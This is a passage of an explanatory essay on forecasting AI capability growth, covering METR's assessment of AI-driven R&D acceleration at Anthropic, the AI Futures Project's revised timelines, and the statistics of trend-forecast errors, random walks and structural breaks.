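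A straight trend line corresponds to the row with *r* = 0. If the true value is 0.2, the line is 1.9 doublings too low after three years and 7.3 too low after five, so its error grows faster than in proportion to the forecast horizon. The no-change forecast misses all 22 doublings after five years, so the trend line still has a skill of 0.89 relative to it. If the true value is 0.5, that skill falls to 0.61. Feedback of this kind makes a trend line less accurate, but it doesn't make the no-change forecast more reasonable.

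The loop can also depend on capability instead of the calendar. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The times add up to 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings in that time. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the limit moves to 80 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so such a formula must fail before its limit. The early doublings take nearly the same time in both cases, so the two are hard to distinguish using past data.

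### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staff numbers, AI use and compute (the computing power available for training). METR was not paid for the assessment.

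METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. To explain the drop to 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

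METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, though they think factors other than AI played a part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

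This evidence gives a better estimate of the current pace than of *r*. The midpoints of the two periods that METR compared are about 15 months apart. If the pace rose smoothly between them, the factor of 1.9 implies an *r* of about 0.65, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 implies an *r* from about 0.1 to 1.3. In the simple model, the total after five years then ranges from about 18 doublings to more than 140, which is too wide to serve as a forecast.

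The pace may also have increased once and then stayed constant, in which case *r* would be zero from now on. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump, at the release of Anthropic's Mythos, but thinks that the newer internal models, which METR's estimate includes, rule this out.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

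Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In the scenario, AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group estimated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, all of its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029.

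They used several methods, and most of them leave out the feedback loop:

| Method | Includes feedback? | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | No | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in research labour | No | Mid-2028 |
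| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Yes | February 2027 |

The closest forecast without feedback is five to seven months later than the full model's. Feedback doesn't explain all of that gap, because runs in the full model also usually start with better research taste. Most of the change in the group's dates therefore comes from the higher measured pace. Feedback makes little difference to these forecasts because they look only about a year ahead, where the rows of the simple table barely differ.

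### Objections about parameters

The main objection to feedback models is that small changes in uncertain parameters produce very different forecasts. Critics of the group's original 2025 model complained that it gave about 40% weight to curves that grow faster than exponentially, and that several such curves fit past data equally well but gave predictions for 2030 ranging from months-long tasks to infinitely long ones. A reader of the December 2025 version found that changing one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets, could delay the arrival of an automated coder until 2042. The change made each doubling as hard as the last, which is arguably what the recent data showed.

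The November update is another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. To get its new date, the group kept the model and discarded every run that did not match the new evidence. The remaining runs come from the tail of the model's distribution, where the group had the least reason to trust it. The date also depends on which evidence the group uses. When it added the requirement of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this implies slower growth in the speed-up than in most of the remaining runs.

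Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and that they could not establish why. They reply that modelling errors are very unlikely to undermine their high-level conclusions. The simple extrapolations support those conclusions to some extent, since they contain no feedback and still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the extrapolations share some data, including Anthropic's own figures and METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent forecasts would be. The group's earlier error was also in the opposite direction from the one critics feared, because the model had predicted that AI would speed up research less than METR found.

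### Objections about compute

Other critics expect a shortage of compute to stop the loop. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and its supply does not grow faster just because AI can do more of the thinking. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, shows how much extra research labour it takes to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to supply all the extra progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

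The next step depends on how labour and compute combine. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, research effort is the square root of labour times compute:

$$\text{effort} = \sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{compute}}$$

With compute fixed, making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra adds that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour boost must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra puts the current figure at around 10, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12. Even so, Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly.

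Extra labour helps less under a stricter bottleneck. Suppose effort is the harmonic mean of labour and compute, which stays low whenever either one is low. With compute fixed, ten times the labour then raises effort only 1.8-fold, and even unlimited labour can at most double it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the new evidence rules out the strongest views of this kind, because extra labour has already roughly doubled progress while compute has not accelerated. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and that some improvements may only appear when companies train larger models.

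METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public report, and a year is much shorter than the forecast horizons at which the choice of *r* matters most. In Davidson's three-stage loop, better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The new evidence strengthens the case for the first stage a great deal, the second somewhat and the third only a little. Davidson concludes that progress still may or may not accelerate once AI has fully automated research, but expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

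## How errors grow around a rising trend

The second step of the sceptical argument is true. Benchmark series are non-stationary, but forecast errors grow much faster in some non-stationary series than in others. Two series can have the same average growth rate and equally variable yearly changes, yet one can be twice as hard to forecast five years ahead. The difference depends on what follows an unusually good or bad year.

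### Stable trends and random walks

Suppose, as in the previous section, that the best result on a benchmark rises by an average of 3 doublings a year. One year, a company releases a better system than anyone expected, and the best result is 1 doubling above the trend.

In a **stable trend**, that lead is temporary. Results scatter around a fixed line, and next year's result will on average be back on it, so growth over the coming year averages only 2 doublings. This could happen if the company had released a system early and its competitors were about to match it.

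In a **random walk with drift**, the lead is permanent. Growth over the coming year still averages 3 doublings, so every later result is 1 doubling higher than it would otherwise have been. This could happen if the company had found a better training method that everyone else then built on.

If *y*(*t*) is the level in doublings and *g* the average yearly growth, the two models are

$$\text{stable trend:}\quad y(t) = a + g\,t + e(t)$$

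$$\text{random walk with drift:}\quad y(t) = y(t-1) + g + n(t)$$

The shocks *e* and *n* average zero and do not depend on earlier shocks. The yearly noise, *K*, is the standard deviation of *n*. Applying the second equation year after year gives a level equal to the starting level, plus *g* for each year, plus the sum of all the shocks so far. In the stable trend, only the current shock affects the level.

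Forecasters who believe in a stable trend extend the fitted line, while those who believe in a random walk start from the latest result and add *g* for each year. This choice accounts for the gap between METR's mid-2029 date for one-month tasks, which comes from extending the line, and the late-2028 date, which comes from starting at o3.

Studies of technology costs usually fitted a line too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used the random walk with drift instead and found its forecasts more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

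### The error of a random walk with drift

The forecast for τ years ahead is *y*(*t*) + *ĝ*τ, where *ĝ* is the forecaster's estimate of the growth rate. The outcome is *y*(*t*) + *g*τ plus the shocks of the next τ years. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\text{error} = (g-\hat g)\,\tau + \big[n(t+1) + \dots + n(t+\tau)\big]$$

The bracket is the part that nobody could have foreseen. Variances of independent shocks add up, so its variance is *K*²τ. The other part comes from misjudging the slope. The forecaster estimates *g* by averaging *m* past yearly changes, which gives an estimate with variance *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, so its variance becomes *K*²τ²/*m*. Past shocks are independent of future ones, and the two variances add:

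$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

As an example, take six yearly results that stand at 0, 2, 6, 10, 13 and 15 doublings above the first. The yearly changes are 2, 4, 4, 3 and 2, so *m* is 5, the average change is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. The forecast for three years after the last result is 15 + 9 = 24 doublings. If *K* really is 1, the errors are:

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the slope | Typical error (doublings) |
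|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 5.5 |

The typical error is the square root of the total variance. New shocks cause most of that variance when the forecast horizon is shorter than the data record, here five years. At longer horizons, error in the estimated slope causes most of it. Having twenty years of data instead of five would reduce the typical error of a five-year forecast only from 3.2 to 2.5 doublings, and unlimited data would reduce it to 2.2. For a ten-year forecast, twenty years of data would reduce the error more, from 5.5 to 3.9 doublings.

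The trend forecast's errors in this series grow without limit, as sceptics expect, but the trend grows faster. The no-change forecast is off by about 9 doublings after three years and 15 after five. The trend forecast's skill relative to the no-change forecast is 0.88 at one year, 0.94 at three and 0.96 at five.

### Why only two points set the slope

When a forecaster averages the yearly changes, the middle results cancel. In the example, the changes add up to 15 − 0, and dividing by five gives an estimated slope of 3. The estimate would be the same if the four middle results had been 1, 4, 8 and 14. In a random walk, ignoring the middle results loses no information about the slope, because the last result already includes every shock since the first.

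Estimating the slope from only the first and last results makes the forecast sensitive to an error in either one. If a lucky test run made the last result 1 doubling too high, the estimated slope would be 0.2 doublings a year too high, and the three-year forecast would be 1.6 doublings too high: 1 from the starting level and 0.6 from the slope. The same error would raise the forecast from a straight line fitted to all six results by slightly less than 1 doubling. Measurement errors do not carry over to the next year's test, so a noisy benchmark behaves partly like a stable trend even if the underlying progress is a random walk.

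In the example, the fitted line has a slope of 3.2 doublings a year and reaches 25.3 doublings after three more years, while the random walk forecast reaches 24. The difference is about five months of progress.

### Estimating the noise as well

So far the forecaster has known *K*. In practice the forecaster estimates it from the same few changes, and five changes give a poor estimate. Farmer and Lafond allow for this when they measure errors in units of the estimated noise *K̂*. The expected squared error is then τ + τ²/*m*, as before, multiplied by

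$$\text{extra factor} = \frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

This factor appears because underestimating the noise raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The estimate of *K*² is right on average, but when it is half the true value the ratio doubles, and when it is one and a half times the true value the ratio falls by only a third. With *m* = 5 the factor is 2, so the typical errors at one, three and five years are 1.5, 3.1 and 4.5 times the estimated noise. The factor is 1.3 with ten yearly changes and 1.07 with 33. With three changes the average ratio is infinite, which is why Farmer and Lafond never use fewer than four.

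The errors also follow Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. In the example, a 95% interval three years ahead would extend 4.3 doublings either side of the forecast if the forecaster knew that *K* was 1. When *K* is estimated to be 1 from five changes, the interval extends 6.1 doublings either side.

### The error of a stable trend

Around a stable trend, shocks do not accumulate. If the forecaster knew the line exactly, the error would be one year's deviation from it, at any distance. The forecaster has to estimate the line, however, and a mistake in its slope grows with τ. For a line fitted to *n* yearly results, with deviations of standard deviation *s*, Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the approximate variance

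$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{4}{n} + \frac{12\,\tau}{n^2} + \frac{12\,\tau^2}{n^3}\right)$$

For a fixed span of data, this also grows with the square of τ in the long run. The coefficient is much smaller than in the random walk, because the whole series helps to estimate the line and the divisor is *n*³ instead of *m*.

A fair comparison needs series whose yearly changes vary equally. In a stable trend, each yearly change contains this year's deviation minus last year's, so its variance is 2*s*². If the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 1, the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.71. The table gives the typical error in doublings for six yearly results, including the error when the forecaster picks the wrong model. It uses the exact regression formula because the approximation is rough for so short a series.

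| True series | Forecast made by | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Adding to the latest result | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Random walk with drift | Extending a fitted line | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Stable trend | Extending a fitted line | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Stable trend | Adding to the latest result | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The error here depends heavily on the nature of the series and little on the forecasting method. Clements and Hendry found the same pattern in general. If the series is a stable trend and the forecaster knows the slope, starting from the latest result doubles the squared error at every distance, compared with starting from the trend line. If the series is a random walk, a fitted line can be very poor at short range, because a line through a long history may pass far from the latest result. With 200 observations, the fitted line's squared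 error is about 28 times that of a forecast starting from the latest result one step ahead, and about 1.2 times far ahead.

### From doublings to dates

If the series is *x* doublings below its forecast and grows by *g* doublings a year, it will reach the forecast level about *x*/*g* years late. For the random walk example, the errors of 1.1, 2.2 and 3.2 doublings become 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 years. For the stable trend they become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 years.

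Written out for the random walk, the date error is

$$\text{date error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}}{g/K}$$

The denominator is the **drift-to-noise ratio**, the average yearly change divided by the standard deviation of yearly changes. It is 3 in the example. If growth were 1 doubling a year with the same noise, the ratio would be 1 and the date error at three years would be 2.2 years instead of 0.7. The ratio has no units, so it is the same whether a forecaster counts in doublings, natural logarithms or points on the Epoch index.

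Dividing the error in level by the forecast slope gives only an approximate delay, because the actual delay depends on the true slope. Suppose the forecast is 9 doublings in three years and true growth is 2 doublings a year. After three years the series is 3 doublings short, so the formula gives a delay of one year, but at 2 doublings a year the remaining distance takes a year and a half. If true growth is 4 doublings a year, the series arrives nine months early, while the formula gives a full year. Symmetric errors in the level therefore produce asymmetric errors in the date, with a longer tail on the late side.

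### Why short series cannot settle the question

The correlation between successive yearly changes could in principle show whether AI benchmarks follow a stable trend or a random walk. Around a stable trend, a high result tends to be followed by less growth than usual, which makes the correlation −0.5. In a random walk it is zero. But an estimate from five changes has a typical error of about 0.45, so the example's measured correlation of exactly zero is only about one standard error from −0.5. Halving that error would take about 20 yearly changes.

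Even then, the test distinguishes only between the two simplest cases. Deviations from a stable trend may last for several years, and shocks to a random walk may partly reverse. Clements and Hendry simulated both. When 90% of each deviation from a stable trend carried over to the next period, the random walk forecast was more accurate with fewer than 50 observations than the correct model, which had more parameters to estimate. When 90% of each shock to a random walk reversed in the next period, the fitted line was more accurate with fewer than 100 observations.

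They also tried both models on British national income from 1870 to 1993, making hindcasts from about 1920. The simple trend line was the least accurate method up to 50 years ahead. Beyond that, trend lines did better than random walks, though few forecasts reach that far. More than a century of data did not clearly show which model forecasts better, and METR's original series covered six years.

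The choice of model still affects how much uncertainty a forecaster reports. In simulations, Clements and Hendry fitted a line to random walks of 100 observations. The standard formula put the average error in the slope at 0.043 percentage points, but the actual error was 0.51, twelve times as large. When they instead fitted a random walk to data scattered around a line, the reported error was ten times too large. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, found that forecasters' intervals tend to be too narrow, because forecasts are often less accurate than a model's fit to past data suggests.

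METR's interval may be too narrow. Its slope of 1.76 doublings a year comes from a line fitted to six years of data. If we assume the series is a random walk with a yearly noise of 1 doubling, the date error four years ahead is about 1.5 years, and an 80% interval would extend almost two years either side. METR's extends one year either side.

### Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk formula on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, including transistors, hard drives, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. The data came from the Performance Curve Database, a collection of cost histories at the Santa Fe Institute, with a few additions. Most of the series were short, often 15 to 20 years.

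For each technology, they made forecasts from every possible past year, using only the six most recent annual costs, which give five yearly changes. From these they estimated the average change and the noise, then forecast the logarithm of the cost for each later year with data. Of the 8,212 possible forecasts, they kept the 6,391 that looked at most 20 years ahead. To combine errors from volatile and steady technologies, they divided each error by the estimated noise.

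The errors grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/*m* across the whole 20 years, as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond had thought it plausible that errors would grow faster, since the effects of shocks to a changing technology might last a very long time, but they found no strong reason in the data to adopt a model with faster error growth.

The size of the errors was another matter. The observed squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that shocks arrive in runs, so that a fraction θ of one year's shock recurs in the next year's change:

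$$y(t) - y(t-1) = g + v(t) + \theta\,v(t-1)$$

When yearly shocks are positively correlated, good years tend to follow good years. Shocks cancel less often, so six years of data are more likely to come from a lucky or unlucky stretch. Annual averaging may be one cause, because it produces this kind of correlation when a cost wanders during the year. Franses (2019), in *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation*, argues that forecasters should often use this model as their benchmark instead of the plain random walk.

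The best match came at θ = 0.63. In the example, this leaves the one-year error at 1.1 doublings but raises the three-year error from 2.2 to 2.7 and the five-year error from 3.2 to 4.0. Converted to errors in dates, these are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 years.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors, so the match in average size does not test the model. The model still gets some support from the fact that this one value fits nearly all 20 distances and gives errors with the predicted *t* distribution. However, when they estimated θ from each technology's own history, the average was only about 0.25, which does not reproduce the errors. They point out that such short series give poor estimates. Another possible reason is that average growth rates change over time, and the higher fitted value may be absorbing the error this adds to a model with constant growth.

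The technologies' growth rates did not change enough to make old data useless. When Farmer and Lafond used longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, the errors fell about as much as they would if the growth rates were constant. Some of the series contain clear changes of trend, and the hindcasts include the resulting errors.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though only the longest series provide evidence at that range.

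The 6,391 forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data and many of their outcomes. Long series also supply far more forecasts than short ones. A 79-year series on milk in the United States accounts for 1,270, a fifth of the total. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial data sets with the same structure and compared the real errors with the simulated ones. They also report that giving each technology equal weight does not change the overall pattern.

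### The technologies missing from the test

Farmer and Lafond got the 53 technologies from a list of 66 by removing those whose improvement was not statistically significant at the 10% level. The 13 they removed include crude oil, petrol, corn, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

Selecting technologies this way suits Farmer and Lafond's purpose of forecasting improving technologies, but it uses information that a forecaster would not have had. Their significance test covers each technology's whole history, including the years they then forecast. Someone who saw six years of falling costs could not have known whether the fall would continue. Technologies that improved for a while and then stalled are among those the test is most likely to remove, and extrapolation fails worst for them. Farmer and Lafond checked their results by dropping random halves of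 the 53 technologies, which does not address this problem.

The exclusion probably affects the direction of the errors more than their growth. The size of the error in the formula does not depend on the average growth rate, so the formula could fit a commodity whose price wanders without a trend as well as it fits a transistor. But if stalled technologies had been included, the hindcasts might have shown more cases of progress slower than forecast.

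People who extrapolate AI trends make a similar selection when they choose which trends to extend. Farmer and Lafond forecast from every six-year window, including those in which costs rose, whereas AI analysts tend to notice a benchmark after a run of rapid progress, which is partly luck. If they extend that run, growth should on average be slower than they forecast, even if the underlying rate does not change.

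The original list is also selective, because the database comes from published studies of falling costs, and researchers seldom write them about products that never got cheaper. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used much of the same data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and warn that it probably has a strong sample bias.

### Does it help to know what drives progress?

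Lafond and colleagues compared the time trend with the **experience curve**, a forecast that includes a cause. The experience curve, also called Wright's law, states that a product's cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, with the simple time trend close behind. That study used stable trends, while Lafond and colleagues used random walks on 51 products, again with six years of data per forecast.

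The experience curve forecasts used the actual future production figures, a large advantage that no real forecaster would have. They were still only slightly more accurate than the time trend forecasts, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. This is because production of most products grew exponentially and adding it up over the years smooths out fluctuations, so the logarithm of cumulative production rose at a nearly constant rate. For solar panels, the experience curve implied that the natural logarithm of the price would fall by 0.1209 a year, and the time trend implied 0.1213.

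AI forecasters are criticized for extending a trend without looking at what drove it. Including drivers such as computing power and research spending is useful when their growth is about to change. If they grow steadily, the forecast will look much like the trend line and have much the same errors. Lafond and colleagues make the same point about policy, since a government that plans to expand production cannot use a time trend to estimate the effect on cost. The experience curve would help that government only if production causes the fall in cost, which Lafond and colleagues do not claim to have shown.

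### Trend forecasts against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared four statistical models with structured surveys of experts. Some models extrapolated costs over time and others over cumulative production. The researchers made forecasts from various past years, at most ten years ahead, and checked them against costs in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the technologies as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen.

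The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models'. Experts have also underestimated how far wind power costs would fall. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind experts forecast lower future costs than those surveyed five years earlier, in 2015, because costs had fallen so much in between.

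Experts may do better when asked how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts these questions and used past technologies of the same type to turn the answers into cost forecasts. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

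Meng and colleagues found that both the models and the experts were too pessimistic. Costs in 2019 were lower than the central forecasts for five of the six technologies, probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector. This is the opposite of the long-range slowdown in Farmer and Lafond's data, and neither result shows which way AI forecasts will err. The five misses are not independent evidence, because the same climate policies affected all the technologies. The researchers warn in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that results for six related technologies over a short period do not show that models beat experts in general.

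### Faster progress comes with more noise

The date errors in the example depend on a yearly noise of 1 doubling, which is an assumption. Farmer and Lafond's data offer one way to check it, because technologies that improved faster were also less steady. A straight-line fit across the 53 technologies gives

$$K \approx 0.02 + 0.76 \times \text{rate}$$

with both quantities in natural logarithms per year. The fit explains 87% of the variation in noise. Farmer and Lafond suggest that faster progress may amplify fluctuations, or that riskier investments may bring larger gains. The table shows the five fastest technologies and solar panels, with their figures converted to halvings of cost. The last column is the random walk formula's date error for a forecast from six years of data.

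| Technology | Halvings of cost a year | Yearly noise (halvings) | Drift-to-noise ratio | Date error three years ahead (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Hard drives | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Laser diodes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Solar panels | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

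None of them has a drift-to-noise ratio of 3. The example's growth of 3 doublings a year is 2.08 in natural logarithms. At that growth rate the fit gives a noise of 1.60, or 2.3 doublings, which lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.3. The date error rises from 0.7 to 1.7 years at three years ahead, and from 1.1 to 2.4 years at five. Under this fit the three-year date error stays close to 1.7 years however fast the series grows, because the noise rises almost in proportion to the growth. The trend forecast would still have a skill of 0.74 against the no-change forecast three years ahead.

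This extrapolates the fit far beyond its data. The fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, and the example grows two and a half times as fast. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than 0.3 a year, so those few points determine the upper end of the line. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve in which noise grows less than proportionally with the rate of improvement. It fits the data somewhat less well, explaining 73% of the variation on its own logarithmic scale. Extended to 3 doublings a year, it gives a noise of 1.2 doublings and a three-year date error of 0.9 years, about half the error from the straight line.

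The cost data therefore suggest that a noise of 1 doubling is on the low side, but they don't show by how much. Measuring the noise directly in an AI series avoids having to infer it from cost data, but an estimate from only five yearly changes could easily be a third too high or too low.

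## When the growth rate itself changes

The error formulas so far assume that a series has one average growth rate, and AI benchmark trends have already violated that assumption. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the best score on the Epoch index became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's task time horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. The third step of the sceptical argument, that forecasts of non-stationary series lose their skill at long range, is most plausible for series whose growth rate changes in this way.

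### Shifts in level and in slope

A **structural break** is a lasting change in a series' level or growth rate. In a level shift, the series jumps once and then grows at its old rate. In a slope shift, the growth rate changes.

In the running example, six yearly results end at 15 doublings, average growth is 3 doublings a year, and the forecast for three years later is 24 doublings. If a level shift adds 2 doublings just after the forecast is made, the forecast is 2 doublings too low at every later date, and the series reaches any forecast level about eight months early. If growth instead rises from 3 to 4 doublings a year, the forecast is 1 doubling too low after one year, 3 after three years and 5 after five. The series reaches the three-year forecast nine months early and the five-year forecast 15 months early.

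Slope shifts are therefore the bigger threat to long-range forecasts, but a trend forecast can still beat the no-change forecast despite a large shift. The table leaves out noise and assumes that the shift happens immediately after a forecast of 3 doublings a year.

| Actual growth (doublings a year) | Trend forecast's error after three years | No-change forecast's error after three years | Skill of the trend forecast |
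|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 18 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | −3 |

The trend forecast and the no-change forecast are equally wrong when actual growth is half the forecast rate. The trend forecast is more accurate when growth is faster than that, however large the acceleration, and the no-change forecast is more accurate when growth is slower. The forecast horizon doesn't affect which is more accurate, because both errors grow in proportion to it. If the growth rate changes partway through the forecast period, the same rule applies to average growth over the whole period.

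METR's 2025 trend line of 1.76 doublings a year would have been less accurate than the no-change forecast only if the doubling time had lengthened from seven months to about 14. For a line at today's pace, a smaller increase would be enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year. Half that rate is a doubling every seven months, the pace before 2024. If progress fell back to that pace, extending the current trend would be barely more accurate than assuming no further progress.

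### Why breaks cause forecast failure

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that structural breaks are the main cause of forecast failure, meaning forecasts that do much worse than the forecaster had reason to expect. A wrong model does much less harm than people tend to think, as long as no break occurs.

Suppose a clinic averages 100 bookings a day, and the weather moves the number by up to 10 either way. A forecaster who ignores the weather and predicts 100 every day loses some accuracy, but the high and low misses balance, and past records show how large they usually are. If a neighbouring clinic then closes and the average rises to 130, those forecasts will be 30 too low on average. A forecaster with a perfect model of the weather would also be 30 too low, because the error comes from using the old average.

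Castle and colleagues call such a change in the average a location shift. They show that if every other number in the model changes but the average stays the same, the forecasts become less accurate but not biased. If the average changes, the errors keep the same sign until the forecaster updates the average. For a growing series, the relevant average is the average growth rate, so a slope shift is a location shift in growth. For the same reason, a trend line that omits a driver such as research spending stays unbiased until growth in that driver changes.

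One way forecasters can protect themselves against a break is to add the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If a model predicted growth of 2% and the economy shrank by 3%, the forecaster subtracts 5 percentage points from the next prediction. Castle and colleagues compare this to insurance, because it removes most of the bias after a break but makes the forecasts noisier when there isn't one.

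They tested the correction on the 2008 recession, using models fitted to British data from 1958 to 2007 and forecasting annual GDP growth one quarter ahead for 14 quarters. A model based only on past growth had a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, and its forecasts were 1.1 points too high on average. The correction reduced the typical error to 1.0 points and the average bias to 0.1. A model that also used inflation and interest rates was among the least accurate, with a typical error of 2.0 points, but almost the same model run on changes instead of levels was among the most accurate, with a typical error of 1.1.

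British unemployment had no such shift from 2009 to 2014, and the correction raised the best model's typical error from 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points. In 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when unemployment did shift, corrected forecasts or simple ones based on the latest figures were the most accurate.

All of these forecasts looked one step ahead and came after the shift had begun to appear in the data. The correction stops a forecaster from repeating a mistake, but it can't prevent the first miss. It also depends on telling a break from a measurement error, because a forecaster should follow a break and ignore an error. A single new data point, such as an AI system scoring far above the trend, isn't enough to show which has happened.

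### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They define a forecast breakdown as a model doing significantly worse on later data than on the data used to fit it. The forecaster chooses a measure of error, such as squared error, and subtracts its average over the fitting period from the error of each forecast. If the average difference is significantly above zero, the forecasts have broken down.

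The word "significantly" matters because some deterioration is normal. In the running example, the straight line through the six results has an average squared error of only 0.36, because it was fitted to pass close to them. If the series is a random walk with drift and the growth rate never changes, the line's expected squared error one year ahead is still about 1.6. A forecaster who treated any increase in error as evidence of a break would often detect breaks that had not happened.

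Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to forecasts of US inflation based on the Phillips curve, a relationship between inflation and unemployment. They found a breakdown and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. They also used the method to predict future breakdowns.

Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that a change in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Forecasts can get worse while the parameters stay the same, because the shocks have become larger, and two parameter shifts can cancel each other out and leave performance unchanged.

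### A growth rate that wanders

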